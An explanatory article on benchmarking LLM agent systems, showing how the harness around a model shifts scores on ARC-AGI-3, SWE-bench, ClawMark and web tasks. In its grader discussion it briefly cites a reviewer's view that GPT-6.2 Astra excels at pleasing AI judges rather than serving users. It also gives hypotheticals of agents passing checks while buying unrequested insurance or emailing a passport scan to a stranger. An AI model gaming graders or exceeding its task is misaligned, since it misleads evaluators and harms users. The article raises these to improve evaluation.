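# Evaluating complete LLM agent systems on web, file and memory tasks

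## What an agent system is and how a benchmark scores one

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with software that lets it carry out tasks. The model on its own only generates text. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and feeds the results back so the model can propose the next step. Companies sell agents for programming, web research, office work and personal errands. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed procedure for scoring the outcome.

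A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it, and the software can make a large difference. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the difference to the test setup. The model scored 100% with a "provider adapter", which carries its reasoning over from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard setup. The ARC Prize Foundation, the organization behind the benchmark, uses the standard setup to compare different companies' models on the same terms.

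The *model* is the language model alone. It takes in text, called its context, and returns either more text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. The *harness*, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the software that runs the model in a loop. It builds the context, executes actions, keeps track of what has happened and determines when to stop. An *agent system* is one model running in one harness, with its tools and memory. For example, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex are two different agent systems even when they run the same model.

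*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent system as H[M], a harness H around a model M. It treats the *environment*, meaning the websites, files and applications the system acts on, as separate from the system. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the same split but lets M stand for several models when a system divides the work among them. A *run* is one attempt by an agent system at one task, and its *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of that attempt.

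### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's flight to Friday and book the usual seat. The booking reference is in a PDF in the user's download folder. The agent has to make the change on the airline's website. "Usual" means an aisle seat, which the user mentioned once, in a conversation two months ago. Zhang and colleagues divide a harness's work into six functions: observe, build context, control, act, update and govern. Guo and colleagues arrive at almost the same six. Real harnesses mix these functions in their code, but the division helps locate where a run went wrong.

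Observing means converting raw signals into something the model can use. The airline's page arrives as thousands of lines of markup or as an image, and the PDF as a file of positioned characters. If the PDF is a scan and the harness only extracts embedded text, the model receives an empty string instead of the booking reference. If the harness strips pop-ups from web pages, the model doesn't see the pop-up about a change fee. A stronger model would do no better unless it happened to request the page or file in another form.

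Then the harness builds the context by selecting and formatting the request, the instructions, the tool descriptions, part of the history and any stored memories. If *g* is the user's goal, *o* the observations so far and *μ* the harness's own notes, the context is *c* = Context(*g*, *o*, *μ*), and the model's output *y* is a sample from M(*y* | *c*). The model has no information beyond *c* and what it learned in training. For example, if the user said two months ago, "I like to sit on the aisle when I travel," and the harness searches old conversations for the word "flight", the preference never gets into *c* and the model books a window seat.

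ARC-AGI-3 offers a measured example of this kind of failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly at the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept a list of past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises old messages instead of dropping them. With both changes, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). OpenAI sells the interface that it recommends here, and it reported only the combined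 effect of the two settings.

Control determines whether the system calls the model again, retries after an error, hands part of the job to another agent, asks the user a question, or stops. Many systems end the run when the model replies without a tool call. If the model writes "I found a Friday flight at 9:40 and will now book it" without calling a tool, the run ends before the flight is booked. If the harness instead prompted the model to continue, the same model would book the flight.

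Acting is the step in which the harness executes the operation the model proposed. For example, the model may propose clicking item 14 in a list of flights, but the page reloads before the click and item 14 is now a different flight, so the harness books the wrong one. The proposal was sensible given what the model had received, and someone who read only the model's outputs would find no mistake.

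After the action, the harness updates its records, which are separate from the state of the environment and may not match it. For example, the harness may note "flight changed" as soon as it submits the form. If the airline rejects the card a second later, every context the harness builds from then on contains a false statement. Some of these records are *persistent memory*, which the system stores in one session and can use in later ones, and the aisle-seat preference should have been stored there.

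Governing, finally, means enforcing permissions and budgets, checking results and handing over the outcome. Requiring the user's consent before any payment makes sense in a product, but it stalls an unattended test because nobody is there to consent. Zhang and colleagues distinguish success from *valid completion*, which means that a run ends normally and delivers something the grader can score, whether right or wrong. An agent can book the wrong flight and still complete the run validly, or book the right one and crash just afterwards.

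The harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. It may contain a ready-made workflow for the kind of task in the test, or use extra computation on repeated attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes runs of GPT-6.2's predecessor in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and execute code. In a maze game with moving guards, the model wrote a maze solver, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and cautions that its human testers had no code interpreter.

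### What a benchmark contains

Turning the flight request into a benchmark task requires specifying five things. The *task* is the instruction the system receives. The *environment* might be a working copy of an airline website plus a folder of files. The *starting state* is everything that must be in place before the run: a reservation for Thursday, the PDF in the folder, and an old conversation with the remark about aisle seats. Unless the benchmark restores that state before every run, the second system tested will find the flight already moved. The *budget* limits steps, tokens, time or money. The *grader* is the procedure that scores the finished run.

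The budget can determine whether a system passes. A system that needs eighty steps to rebook the flight fails under a cap of fifty steps but passes under a cap of a hundred. Chance also affects results, because a model can give different responses to the same context. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran tasks repeatedly and averaged the outcomes. They also matched tool permissions, resource budgets and stopping conditions across the harnesses they compared.

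In ARC-AGI-3, the environment is a game with several levels, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize first had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The score compares a system's action count with that baseline, so a system that finishes a level in more actions gets a lower score. The score therefore differs from the share of games solved. People can solve every public game, but OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on them.

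### Three kinds of grader

The simplest grader compares a short answer with a stored one. For example, a task might end with the question "What time does the new flight leave?", with 9:40 as the stored answer. This method takes little computation and gives the same result every time. However, a correct answer doesn't show that the system booked anything, since it could have read the time from the timetable. A correct guess or an answer found in a leaked copy of the benchmark also earns full credit. A strict grader may reject a correct answer written differently, such as "twenty to ten".

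A state check instead inspects the environment after the run. For the flight, it would query the airline's database and require exactly one active reservation, on Friday, in an aisle seat. A system that only reports success gets no credit. But if the check's author thought only of the reservation, a system can pass even if it also bought travel insurance or emailed the passport scan to a stranger. The check can also fail a good result if the task has several good outcomes and the author anticipated only one. A state check also needs access to the site's records, which people who build a copy of a website have but people testing on a real airline's site usually lack.

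An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the final answer, or the whole trajectory, and scores it against a rubric. The rubric might cover whether the agent chose an aisle seat and whether it told the user about the change fee before paying. An LLM judge suits tasks with no single right answer, and it can catch misconduct along the way that a check of the final state would miss. But the judge works only from text and screenshots, so it may accept a confident summary of a booking that never went through. Changing the judge model or rewording the rubric can also change the scores.

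A system may also become good at pleasing judges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, given without measurements, but the problem could affect any benchmark that relies on a judge. Benchmark builders can reduce it by combining methods, for example by using a state check for the reservation and a judge for the message to the user.

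### Choosing a system and comparing models

People use benchmark scores to decide which system to use or which model is better, and on ARC-AGI-3 these two questions now have different answers. Someone who wants flights rebooked is choosing a system, and the harness is part of that product. Someone who plans to put a model into their own harness, or who follows the progress of models over time, needs to compare the models themselves.

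| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Faisal gives the standard-harness scores for the first three models and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon; the GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the harness, but this is very probably an adapter score, because the same list shows the adapter scores for the other models. Fable 5.2 beats OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by almost eleven points on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points when each model uses its own company's context handling.

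Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mismatch and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, an improvement of 55 points over Sol. The change of harness added the other 37 points. It also had a larger effect than the setting for how much the model reasons before it moves. With that setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, far above its best result on the standard harness.

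The adapter column ranks systems, while the standard column ranks models within one particular harness. Holding the harness constant removes one source of unfairness, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its official scores on that ground after OpenAI's experiment. But a shared harness might not suit every model equally. In ARC Prize's standard harness, each model picks the notes it will carry forward. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so they have had little practice with a harness that removes it. ARC Prize responds that a truly general intelligence should cope with these conditions. That is a fair thing to test, but the scores measure how well a model works from its own notes in this harness, and the ranking could change in another.

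To learn about models in general, researchers need a *crossed comparison*, which runs every chosen model in every chosen harness on the same tasks. If one model leads in every harness, the harness probably doesn't explain its lead. If the ranking changes between harnesses, which model is better depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison with four models and four harnesses.

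## Four models run in four harnesses

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published their crossed comparison in October 2026. The four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, all come from Chinese companies. The four harnesses, OpenCode, Pi CLI, DeepAgents and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are general-purpose programs that accept models from different suppliers. None of the models ran in a harness made by its own developer.

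The systems worked on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Work | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | 45 | Fixing reported problems in Python projects | The project's tests |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | Technical jobs on a command line | A test script for each task |
| VitaBench | 400 | Deliveries, shop services and travel for a simulated customer | An LLM judge, all or nothing |
| LOCA-Bench | 75 | Bringing applications to an exact target state, with very long contexts | A state check |
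| ClawMark | 100 | Office work over several simulated days | State checks with partial credit |
| AgentSkillOS | 30 | Choosing from 200 "skills" (packages of instructions) and producing files | The benchmark's own evaluator |

SWE-bench-45 consists of the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. These are all the tasks that people estimated would take an experienced developer at least an hour.

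Each system attempted each task four times. The team didn't run DeepSeek on ClawMark or AgentSkillOS because it can't process images. They also ran two fixed systems for reference, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness. They repeated AgentSkillOS with 900 skills. These runs produced 52,168 trajectories in total.

Every run of a task began in a fresh sandbox with the same starting state. The harnesses had the same permissions and budgets, but each used its own prompts, context handling, retries and stopping rules. The experiment can therefore show that MiniMax does better in OpenCode than in Codex CLI, but not which part of OpenCode is responsible.

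### Valid completion, Fit and the interaction residual

The first measure, the Valid Completion Rate (VCR), is the share of runs that are valid completions. Let *N* be 1 if a run ends normally, let *V* be 1 if it leaves something the grader can score, and let both be 0 otherwise. With *U* = *N* × *V*:

VCR = Σ *U* / (number of tasks × number of attempts)

On SWE-bench-45, 25 runs fixed the problem but ended abnormally, so they don't count as valid completions.

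*Fit* combines completion with success. If *S* is the task score from 0 to 1, then *J* is the average of *U* × *S*, and a run that ends abnormally earns nothing however good its work was. For each benchmark, *J* is then divided by the best *J* that the same model reached in any of the harnesses:

Fit(model, harness) = 100 × average over benchmarks of [*J* in this harness / *J* in the model's best harness]

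If a model scores 30 on a benchmark in one harness and 60 in its best one, that benchmark contributes 50 to the model's Fit in the first harness. Fit compares harnesses for a given model and doesn't measure how good the model is. Qwen has the lowest average score on five of the six benchmarks, but Qwen in Codex CLI has the highest Fit of any pairing, at 91.2.

Zhang and colleagues rank the harnesses by the geometric mean of Fit over the three models that ran on all six benchmarks, which penalises a harness that works badly with one model. OpenCode comes first with 87.5, followed by Pi CLI (77.1), Codex CLI (73.6) and DeepAgents (64.2). OpenCode stays first when any one model or benchmark is left out, but the order below it is less stable. Without Kimi, Codex CLI overtakes Pi CLI, and without LOCA-Bench, it falls behind DeepAgents.

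The third measure is the *interaction residual*, which is the part of a pairing's result that the averages of its model and its harness don't predict:

residual = result of the pairing − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Zero means that the two averages predict the result exactly. A positive residual means that the pairing did better than they predict.

### MiniMax and DeepSeek change places

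Zhang and colleagues apply the residual formula to valid completion. It works equally well on task scores. These are the percentages of SWE-bench-45 attempts that solved the task, for two of the models and two of the harnesses:

| | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 36.11 | 32.22 | 34.17 |
| MiniMax | 30.56 | 62.78 | 46.67 |
| Average | 33.34 | 47.50 | 40.42 |

DeepSeek leads MiniMax by more than five points in Codex CLI, but MiniMax leads by more than thirty in OpenCode. A leaderboard's ranking of the two models would therefore depend on which harness it used.

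MiniMax's average is 6.25 points above the overall average, and OpenCode's is 7.08 points above it. If those advantages were additive, MiniMax in OpenCode would score 53.75. It scored 62.78, so the residual is about +9.0 points. Calculated across all four models and all four harnesses, the residual is +9.4.

The evidence for this reversal is stronger in OpenCode than in Codex CLI. Each model had 180 runs in each harness. In OpenCode, MiniMax solved 113 and DeepSeek solved 58, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. In Codex CLI, DeepSeek solved 65 and MiniMax solved 55, which could easily be chance, so it remains uncertain whether DeepSeek is the better model there. MiniMax clearly gains a great deal from the switch to OpenCode, while DeepSeek doesn't.

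MiniMax does worse in Codex CLI than in OpenCode, partly because fewer of its runs finish properly. Its VCR is 71% in Codex CLI and 95% in OpenCode. Its valid completions also solve the task less often, 43% of the time in Codex CLI compared with at least 60% in OpenCode.

How well Codex CLI suits MiniMax depends on the task. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax solves 87% of attempts in Codex CLI, compared with 21% in OpenCode, and beats GPT-5.5, which solves 76% in Codex CLI. Kimi's results also depend on the task. Among valid completions, its residual with Codex CLI is −17.6 points on SWE-bench-45 and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench. The average over all six benchmarks is +0.1, which on its own would suggest no interaction between Kimi and Codex CLI.

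### Kimi's tidy failures on ClawMark

ClawMark's grader inspects the simulated office services after each run and awards partial credit. Kimi's results there are the strangest in the experiment:

| Harness | Kimi's score | VCR | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.36 | 88% | 3.2 million |
| DeepAgents | 58.65 | 53% | 9.7 million |
| Codex CLI | 11.96 | 100% | 0.17 million |
| Pi CLI | 11.93 | 99% | 0.06 million |

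Kimi almost always finishes normally in two of the harnesses, but it scores almost nothing in both. It scores much higher in DeepAgents, where nearly half its runs end abnormally, and those runs contribute almost a third of its score. Codex CLI can handle ClawMark, since MiniMax scores 58 in it and Qwen 61, so the problem arises from running Kimi in that harness.

One possible cause is that Kimi's private reasoning sometimes includes a planned action, but the response that follows contains neither a tool call nor visible text, so the harness has nothing to execute. Zhang and colleagues used a script to search for such cases in Kimi's 400 runs per harness. They found them in 40.5% of the runs in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI, and none in OpenCode or DeepAgents.

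This problem accounts for very little of the gap, even though it occurs only in the two harnesses with very low scores. Within each of those harnesses, the affected runs score less than 1.3 points below the others. If every affected run had scored as well as the unaffected ones, Kimi's average would rise by about half a point in Pi CLI and a tenth of a point in Codex CLI, while the gap to OpenCode is 58 points. Pi CLI also has six times as many affected runs as Codex CLI but practically the same score.

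Most of the failure therefore remains unexplained. A run in Codex CLI uses about a nineteenth as many tokens as one in OpenCode, which suggests that the Codex CLI runs stop early. Even the best of Kimi's four attempts at each task averages only 12.2 in Codex CLI, so nearly all attempts get about the same score. Perhaps a system gets around 12 points for leaving the simulated office untouched, but the paper doesn't test this. The audit's criterion is also narrow, because it doesn't count a response in which the model tells the user what it will do next but makes no tool call, though in many harnesses that ends the run too.

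A system can also score low even when its valid completions are good. MiniMax in Codex CLI scores 36.4 on AgentSkillOS, but the 37% of its runs that are valid completions average about 95. Codex CLI's losses on this benchmark come mostly from runs that end normally without leaving a file where the grader looks for it. A developer could probably fix that without changing the model. Kimi's runs on ClawMark need a different investigation, and VCR is useful for distinguishing the two situations.

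### Whether the model or the harness matters more

Researchers who have run crossed comparisons disagree about the size of harness effects. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested three inexpensive models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) in three frameworks, which are software libraries for building harnesses (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex). The team built the same design in each framework and kept the framework's default prompts and error handling. The three benchmarks covered cooperation between agents, bargaining, and resistance to attacks by another agent.

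Changing the model moved the score by 14.2 points on average, and changing the framework moved it by 12.4. Emde and colleagues conclude that, among models of similar cost and capability, the framework matters about as much as the model. In the example they find most striking, Haiku scored 90.4 on a set of travel tasks in smolagents but 59.5 in LlamaIndex.

They also traced one bad pairing of model and harness to its cause, which no one has yet done for Kimi on ClawMark. The smolagents framework requires a tool call at every step, and GPT-5-mini repeatedly used those calls to ask the simulated user clarifying questions. The benchmark allows five questions. After that, the tool returned the message "max turns reached", which the model misread, and it called the same tool up to 23 times with the question reworded. The failure required both the forced tool calls and the model's tendency to ask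 questions.

Bandel and colleagues at IBM found contrary evidence in Exgentic, a comparison of five models in five agent architectures on six benchmarks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that the choice of model explained more of the variation among Exgentic's closed-source models than the architecture did, although the architecture still mattered for a given model.

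In *Harness-Bench*, a third and larger comparison, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and programming tasks. They also ran seven of the models on 26 tasks with images. They divided each task into modules, such as an updated record or a consistent report. The score is *Q* = *g* × Σ *wx*, where *x* is 1 if a module passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, *w* is the module's weight, and *g* is 0 if the system did something prohibited and 1 otherwise. Each system attempted each task only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

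The table below puts these experiments on one scale. The range across models is the gap between the best and worst model in a harness, averaged over the harnesses. The range across harnesses is the gap between the best and worst harness for a model, averaged over the models. Emde and colleagues report their ranges directly, and the rest are calculated from the published scores.

| Comparison | Range across models | Range across harnesses |
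|---|---|---|
| Emde and colleagues, three similar models | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| Yao and colleagues, eight models run through their makers' services | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 20.0 | 9.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, VitaBench | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, LOCA-Bench | 24.5 | 44.4 |

A good deal of the disagreement comes from how widely the tested models vary in ability. Among the eight models that Yao and colleagues accessed through their makers' services, the choice of model and the choice of harness matter equally. Adding two smaller models run locally, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, makes the model look twice as important. On VitaBench, excluding Qwen, the weakest model there, also reduces the range across models from 21.5 points to 8.7, close to the 7.0 across harnesses.

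How much the harnesses differ matters in the same way. Most models get their lowest score on the general tasks in Nanobot, one of the seven harnesses. Without it, the eight models' average range across harnesses drops from 6.6 points to 4.5, while the range across models hardly changes. A researcher can unintentionally make either factor look dominant by the choice of models and harnesses.

But these ranges can't be the whole explanation, because VitaBench and LOCA-Bench involved the same four models and four harnesses. Zhang and colleagues calculate that on LOCA-Bench the harness accounts for 67% of the variation between pairings, the model for 9% and the interaction for 23%. The same calculation on their VitaBench scores gives 3% for the harness, 86% for the model and 11% for the interaction. So the tasks matter as well. On VitaBench, the rules disabled the harnesses' own file, shell and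 browsing tools and let the agent act only through the simulated businesses' interfaces, which left the harnesses less room to differ. LOCA-Bench fills the context with up to 256,000 tokens, and the harness controls what stays in it.

Exgentic's results could be consistent with the others if its models were far apart in capability or its tasks gave the harness little to do. Rodionov doesn't report how far apart the models were, so this is a guess. Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which models and harnesses are compared, and on what type of task.

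The benefit of choosing a separate harness for each model also depends on how success is measured. Yao and colleagues chose the harnesses using some of the tasks and measured the benefit on the rest. Compared with a single shared harness, the average score changed by less than 0.15 points in either direction, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. This gives people who need fully completed tasks a small reason to match harness to model, though those who can use partly finished work might not bother.

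### The case for mandatory disclosure

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, by a separate team (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), argues that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the harness is public. It proposes that every benchmark submission include a "Harness Card" covering seven areas: running conditions, tools, context handling, the control loop, logging, verification and permissions. Researchers would then compare models either in one locked harness or through a crossed comparison.

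The paper supports this demand with a bolder claim, the Binding Constraint Thesis. The thesis states that, for long tasks and leading models of comparable capability, harness variance is often at least as large as model variance. If *B*(*M*, *H*) is the score of model *M* in harness *H*, then harness variance is the variance of *B* when only the harness changes, and model variance is the variance of *B* when only the model changes.

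Yao and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. A model receives only the context that the harness builds, so they treat the harness as the controller of a feedback loop. They conclude that recovery from errors and retention of information belong to the harness and don't improve with a better model. This goes too far, because whether a run recovered in the Goose harness depended on the model. Goose has no dedicated tool for reading text files. Qwen repeatedly called a reading tool that didn't exist, while other models read the files through the command line.

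The authors' own experiment crosses three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs each:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Average harness variance is 7.8 times average model variance. But a large ratio was almost guaranteed, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from bare to fully equipped. The minimal harness had no context compression, no retries after tool failures and no checking. Without it, the ratio falls to about 3.3, so harness variance is still larger than model variance. The researchers also say that 7.8 isn't universal.

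They also count six ranking reversals out of nine possible. Three of the reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run out of 200. Models this close will change order between harnesses, and also between two runs in the same harness.

The other main evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in its standard harness, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. The figures come from a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. They include a second harness for only one model, and that model's maker built the harness for it. They show that changing the harness can affect the score more than switching between leading models, but not how often it does.

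Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that adding a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which they present as an interaction between model and harness. But the tool added between 2.1 and 2.2 points across models, and gains this similar mean there is almost no interaction. The order could change only if the two models were practically tied, or if only one had the tool.

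The paper also credits the harness with variance that belongs to both the harness and the model. It splits the total variance into model, harness and interaction, then adds the interaction to the harness's share before comparing it with the model's share. On SWE-bench-45, the variance in the scores from Zhang and colleagues is 34% model, 34% harness and 32% interaction, so adding the interaction to either the model or the harness brings that share to two thirds.

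The thesis is thus weaker than its name suggests. The authors say that a crossed experiment could refute it by showing that results on long tasks vary more across comparable models than across harnesses. Emde and colleagues come close to showing this, with an average standard deviation of 7.5 points across models and 6.5 across frameworks, but not all their tasks are clearly long.

The case for disclosing the harness doesn't depend on the thesis, however. If changing the harness typically moves a score by six or seven points, and the models also differ by six or seven, then scores reported without naming the harness can rank the models wrongly. The two effects only need to be of similar size, and most of the evidence supports that for models of similar capability.

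Stronger models seem to depend less on the harness, but it still affects their results. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the higher a model's average score, the less that score varied between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Their best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still completed between 23% and 32% of the general tasks in full, depending on the harness. GPT-6 Astra, an even stronger model, gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 when its context handling changed.

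Testing every model in one standard harness might be simpler, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept the resulting ranking as valid only for that harness. Using only Codex CLI would have hidden MiniMax's best performance on SWE-bench-45, and using only OpenCode would have hidden its best performance on LOCA-Bench.

More seriously, readers can't use a Harness Card to correct a score. They would have learned from it that smolagents forces a tool call at every step, but hardly anyone would have predicted 23 futile repetitions. Zhang and colleagues had Kimi's complete logs and still couldn't explain most of its 58-point gap. A card does help readers spot comparisons that don't hold the harness constant, and it helps other researchers repeat a test. Measuring how much the harness contributed requires running the models in more than one harness.

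Testing models in more than one harness need not cost much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest a minimum of two models in two harnesses, and their own 1,800 runs across nine pairings cost $216. Longer tasks and more expensive models would cost considerably more, but benchmark developers could run each model in each harness on a small sample of tasks and name the harness used for the rest.

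## Ranking systems and ranking models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

On most public leaderboards, developers enter whichever model and harness they have combined, so two models seldom appear in the same harness. Researchers at Princeton University maintain the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a large attempt to fill in the missing combinations. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Before these runs, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

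The benchmarks cover programming, scientific computing, customer service and the web. In the conference version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say they surveyed 30 benchmarks and kept those whose tasks best matched the ability they were meant to measure. They left out cybersecurity benchmarks because these were hard to connect to their software.

That software passes tasks to a harness, runs each task on its own virtual machine, records every model call and its price, and grades the result. The paper calls it the "HAL harness", but it isn't a harness in the usual sense because it launches other harnesses, which run the agent loop. Connecting a benchmark used to take about a week of work, and running it could take weeks more. An evaluation now takes hours because hundreds of machines run in parallel.

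Shared software also removes some errors that can look like differences between models. For example, if a company's servers reject a call because too many arrive at once, and the harness doesn't retry, the grader records a wrong answer. Researchers can't control other errors, such as when Together AI, a company that hosts open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Tests before and after the change measured different models.

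### Three benchmarks for the web

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of HAL's data, quotes a task that asks for used Audis made before 2015 on a car-price site, sorted by lowest price. The system has to operate the site's filters, and it doesn't produce a short answer that can be compared with a stored one. Xue, Qi and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had people judge the runs in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). Most of the agents they tested did no better than SeeAct, a simple harness from early 2024, although the agents' developers had reported much higher scores on an older benchmark.

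AssistantBench has 214 questions that take a person several minutes of browsing to answer. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) built it by asking 18 people for searches they had recently made, then asking crowdworkers for time-consuming ones from their own fields. A typical question is which gyms near a certain park offer classes before 7 a.m. The system has to find the gyms on a map and then check each gym's timetable. The grader awards partial credit.

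GAIA's 466 questions combine web search with calculation and with files such as spreadsheets and recordings. One question, reproduced in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. Each question has one correct answer, and the grader requires an exact match (*JoyAgent-JDGenie*, 2025). The easiest questions take at most five steps. No GAIA question involves uploading a file or posting a comment, according to *AIOS* (2024). When *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%.

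HAL uses all of Online-Mind2Web, but only the tasks with public answers from AssistantBench (33) and GAIA (165). Each AssistantBench task is therefore worth about three percentage points.

### How scores and costs moved

On Online-Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues compared SeeAct, which works from screenshots, with Browser-Use, which controls the browser through an automation library. They ran ten model settings in both. "High" and "low" refer to how much the model reasons before it acts.

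| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% ($171) | 32.0% ($736) |
| o3 | 39.0% ($259) | 29.0% ($372) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% ($246) | 40.0% ($1,577) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.7% ($326) | 39.3% ($1,610) |
| o4-mini, high | 32.0% ($229) | 20.0% ($298) |
| o4-mini, low | 31.7% ($162) | 18.3% ($201) |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% ($271) | 36.3% ($237) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.3% ($368) | 39.3% ($1,152) |
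| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% ($292) | 38.3% ($926) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% ($5) | 29.0% ($9) |

SeeAct and Browser-Use perform almost equally well on average, at 33.4% and 32.2%, but the choice between them matters a great deal for individual models. GPT-5 is first in SeeAct and sixth in Browser-Use, a reversal like those in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues say that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct, although GPT-4.1 is an exception.

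Costs differ much more than scores. The same ten settings cost about three times as much in Browser-Use as in SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct and scored two points lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 29% in Browser-Use for $9. The researchers did not test Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study, on this benchmark because they estimated that doing so would cost about $20,000.

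GAIA also has results from two harnesses. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research specialises in web research, while the HAL Generalist Agent is general-purpose, with a search tool, a browser, a command line and a Python interpreter. Kapoor and colleagues found that general-purpose harnesses usually score lower than specialised ones, but their evidence comes mainly from programming and from reproducing scientific results. On GAIA, the generalist harness scored higher with six of the nine model settings that ran in both. They left these runs out of their main analysis because some models were missing.

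Two of the GAIA results look suspicious. In Open Deep Research, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% and its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 28.5%. In the generalist harness, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% without extended reasoning and 64.8% with it. These may be real effects, but a technical fault that spoiled a whole batch of runs would look the same. Most combinations ran only once because repeating them was too expensive, so the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

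The original study ran AssistantBench only with Browser-Use. OpenAI's o3 came first, scoring 38.8% at a cost of $15, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.3% at a cost of $385. The trajectories later showed that part of that gap comes from the wording of the task.

### More reasoning often didn't help

Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at two reasoning settings each, with the harness and benchmark held constant. Across 36 comparisons, accuracy at the higher setting was lower in 17, the same in 4 and higher in 15. They write in their abstract that more reasoning reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but that is true only if the 4 ties are counted as reductions.

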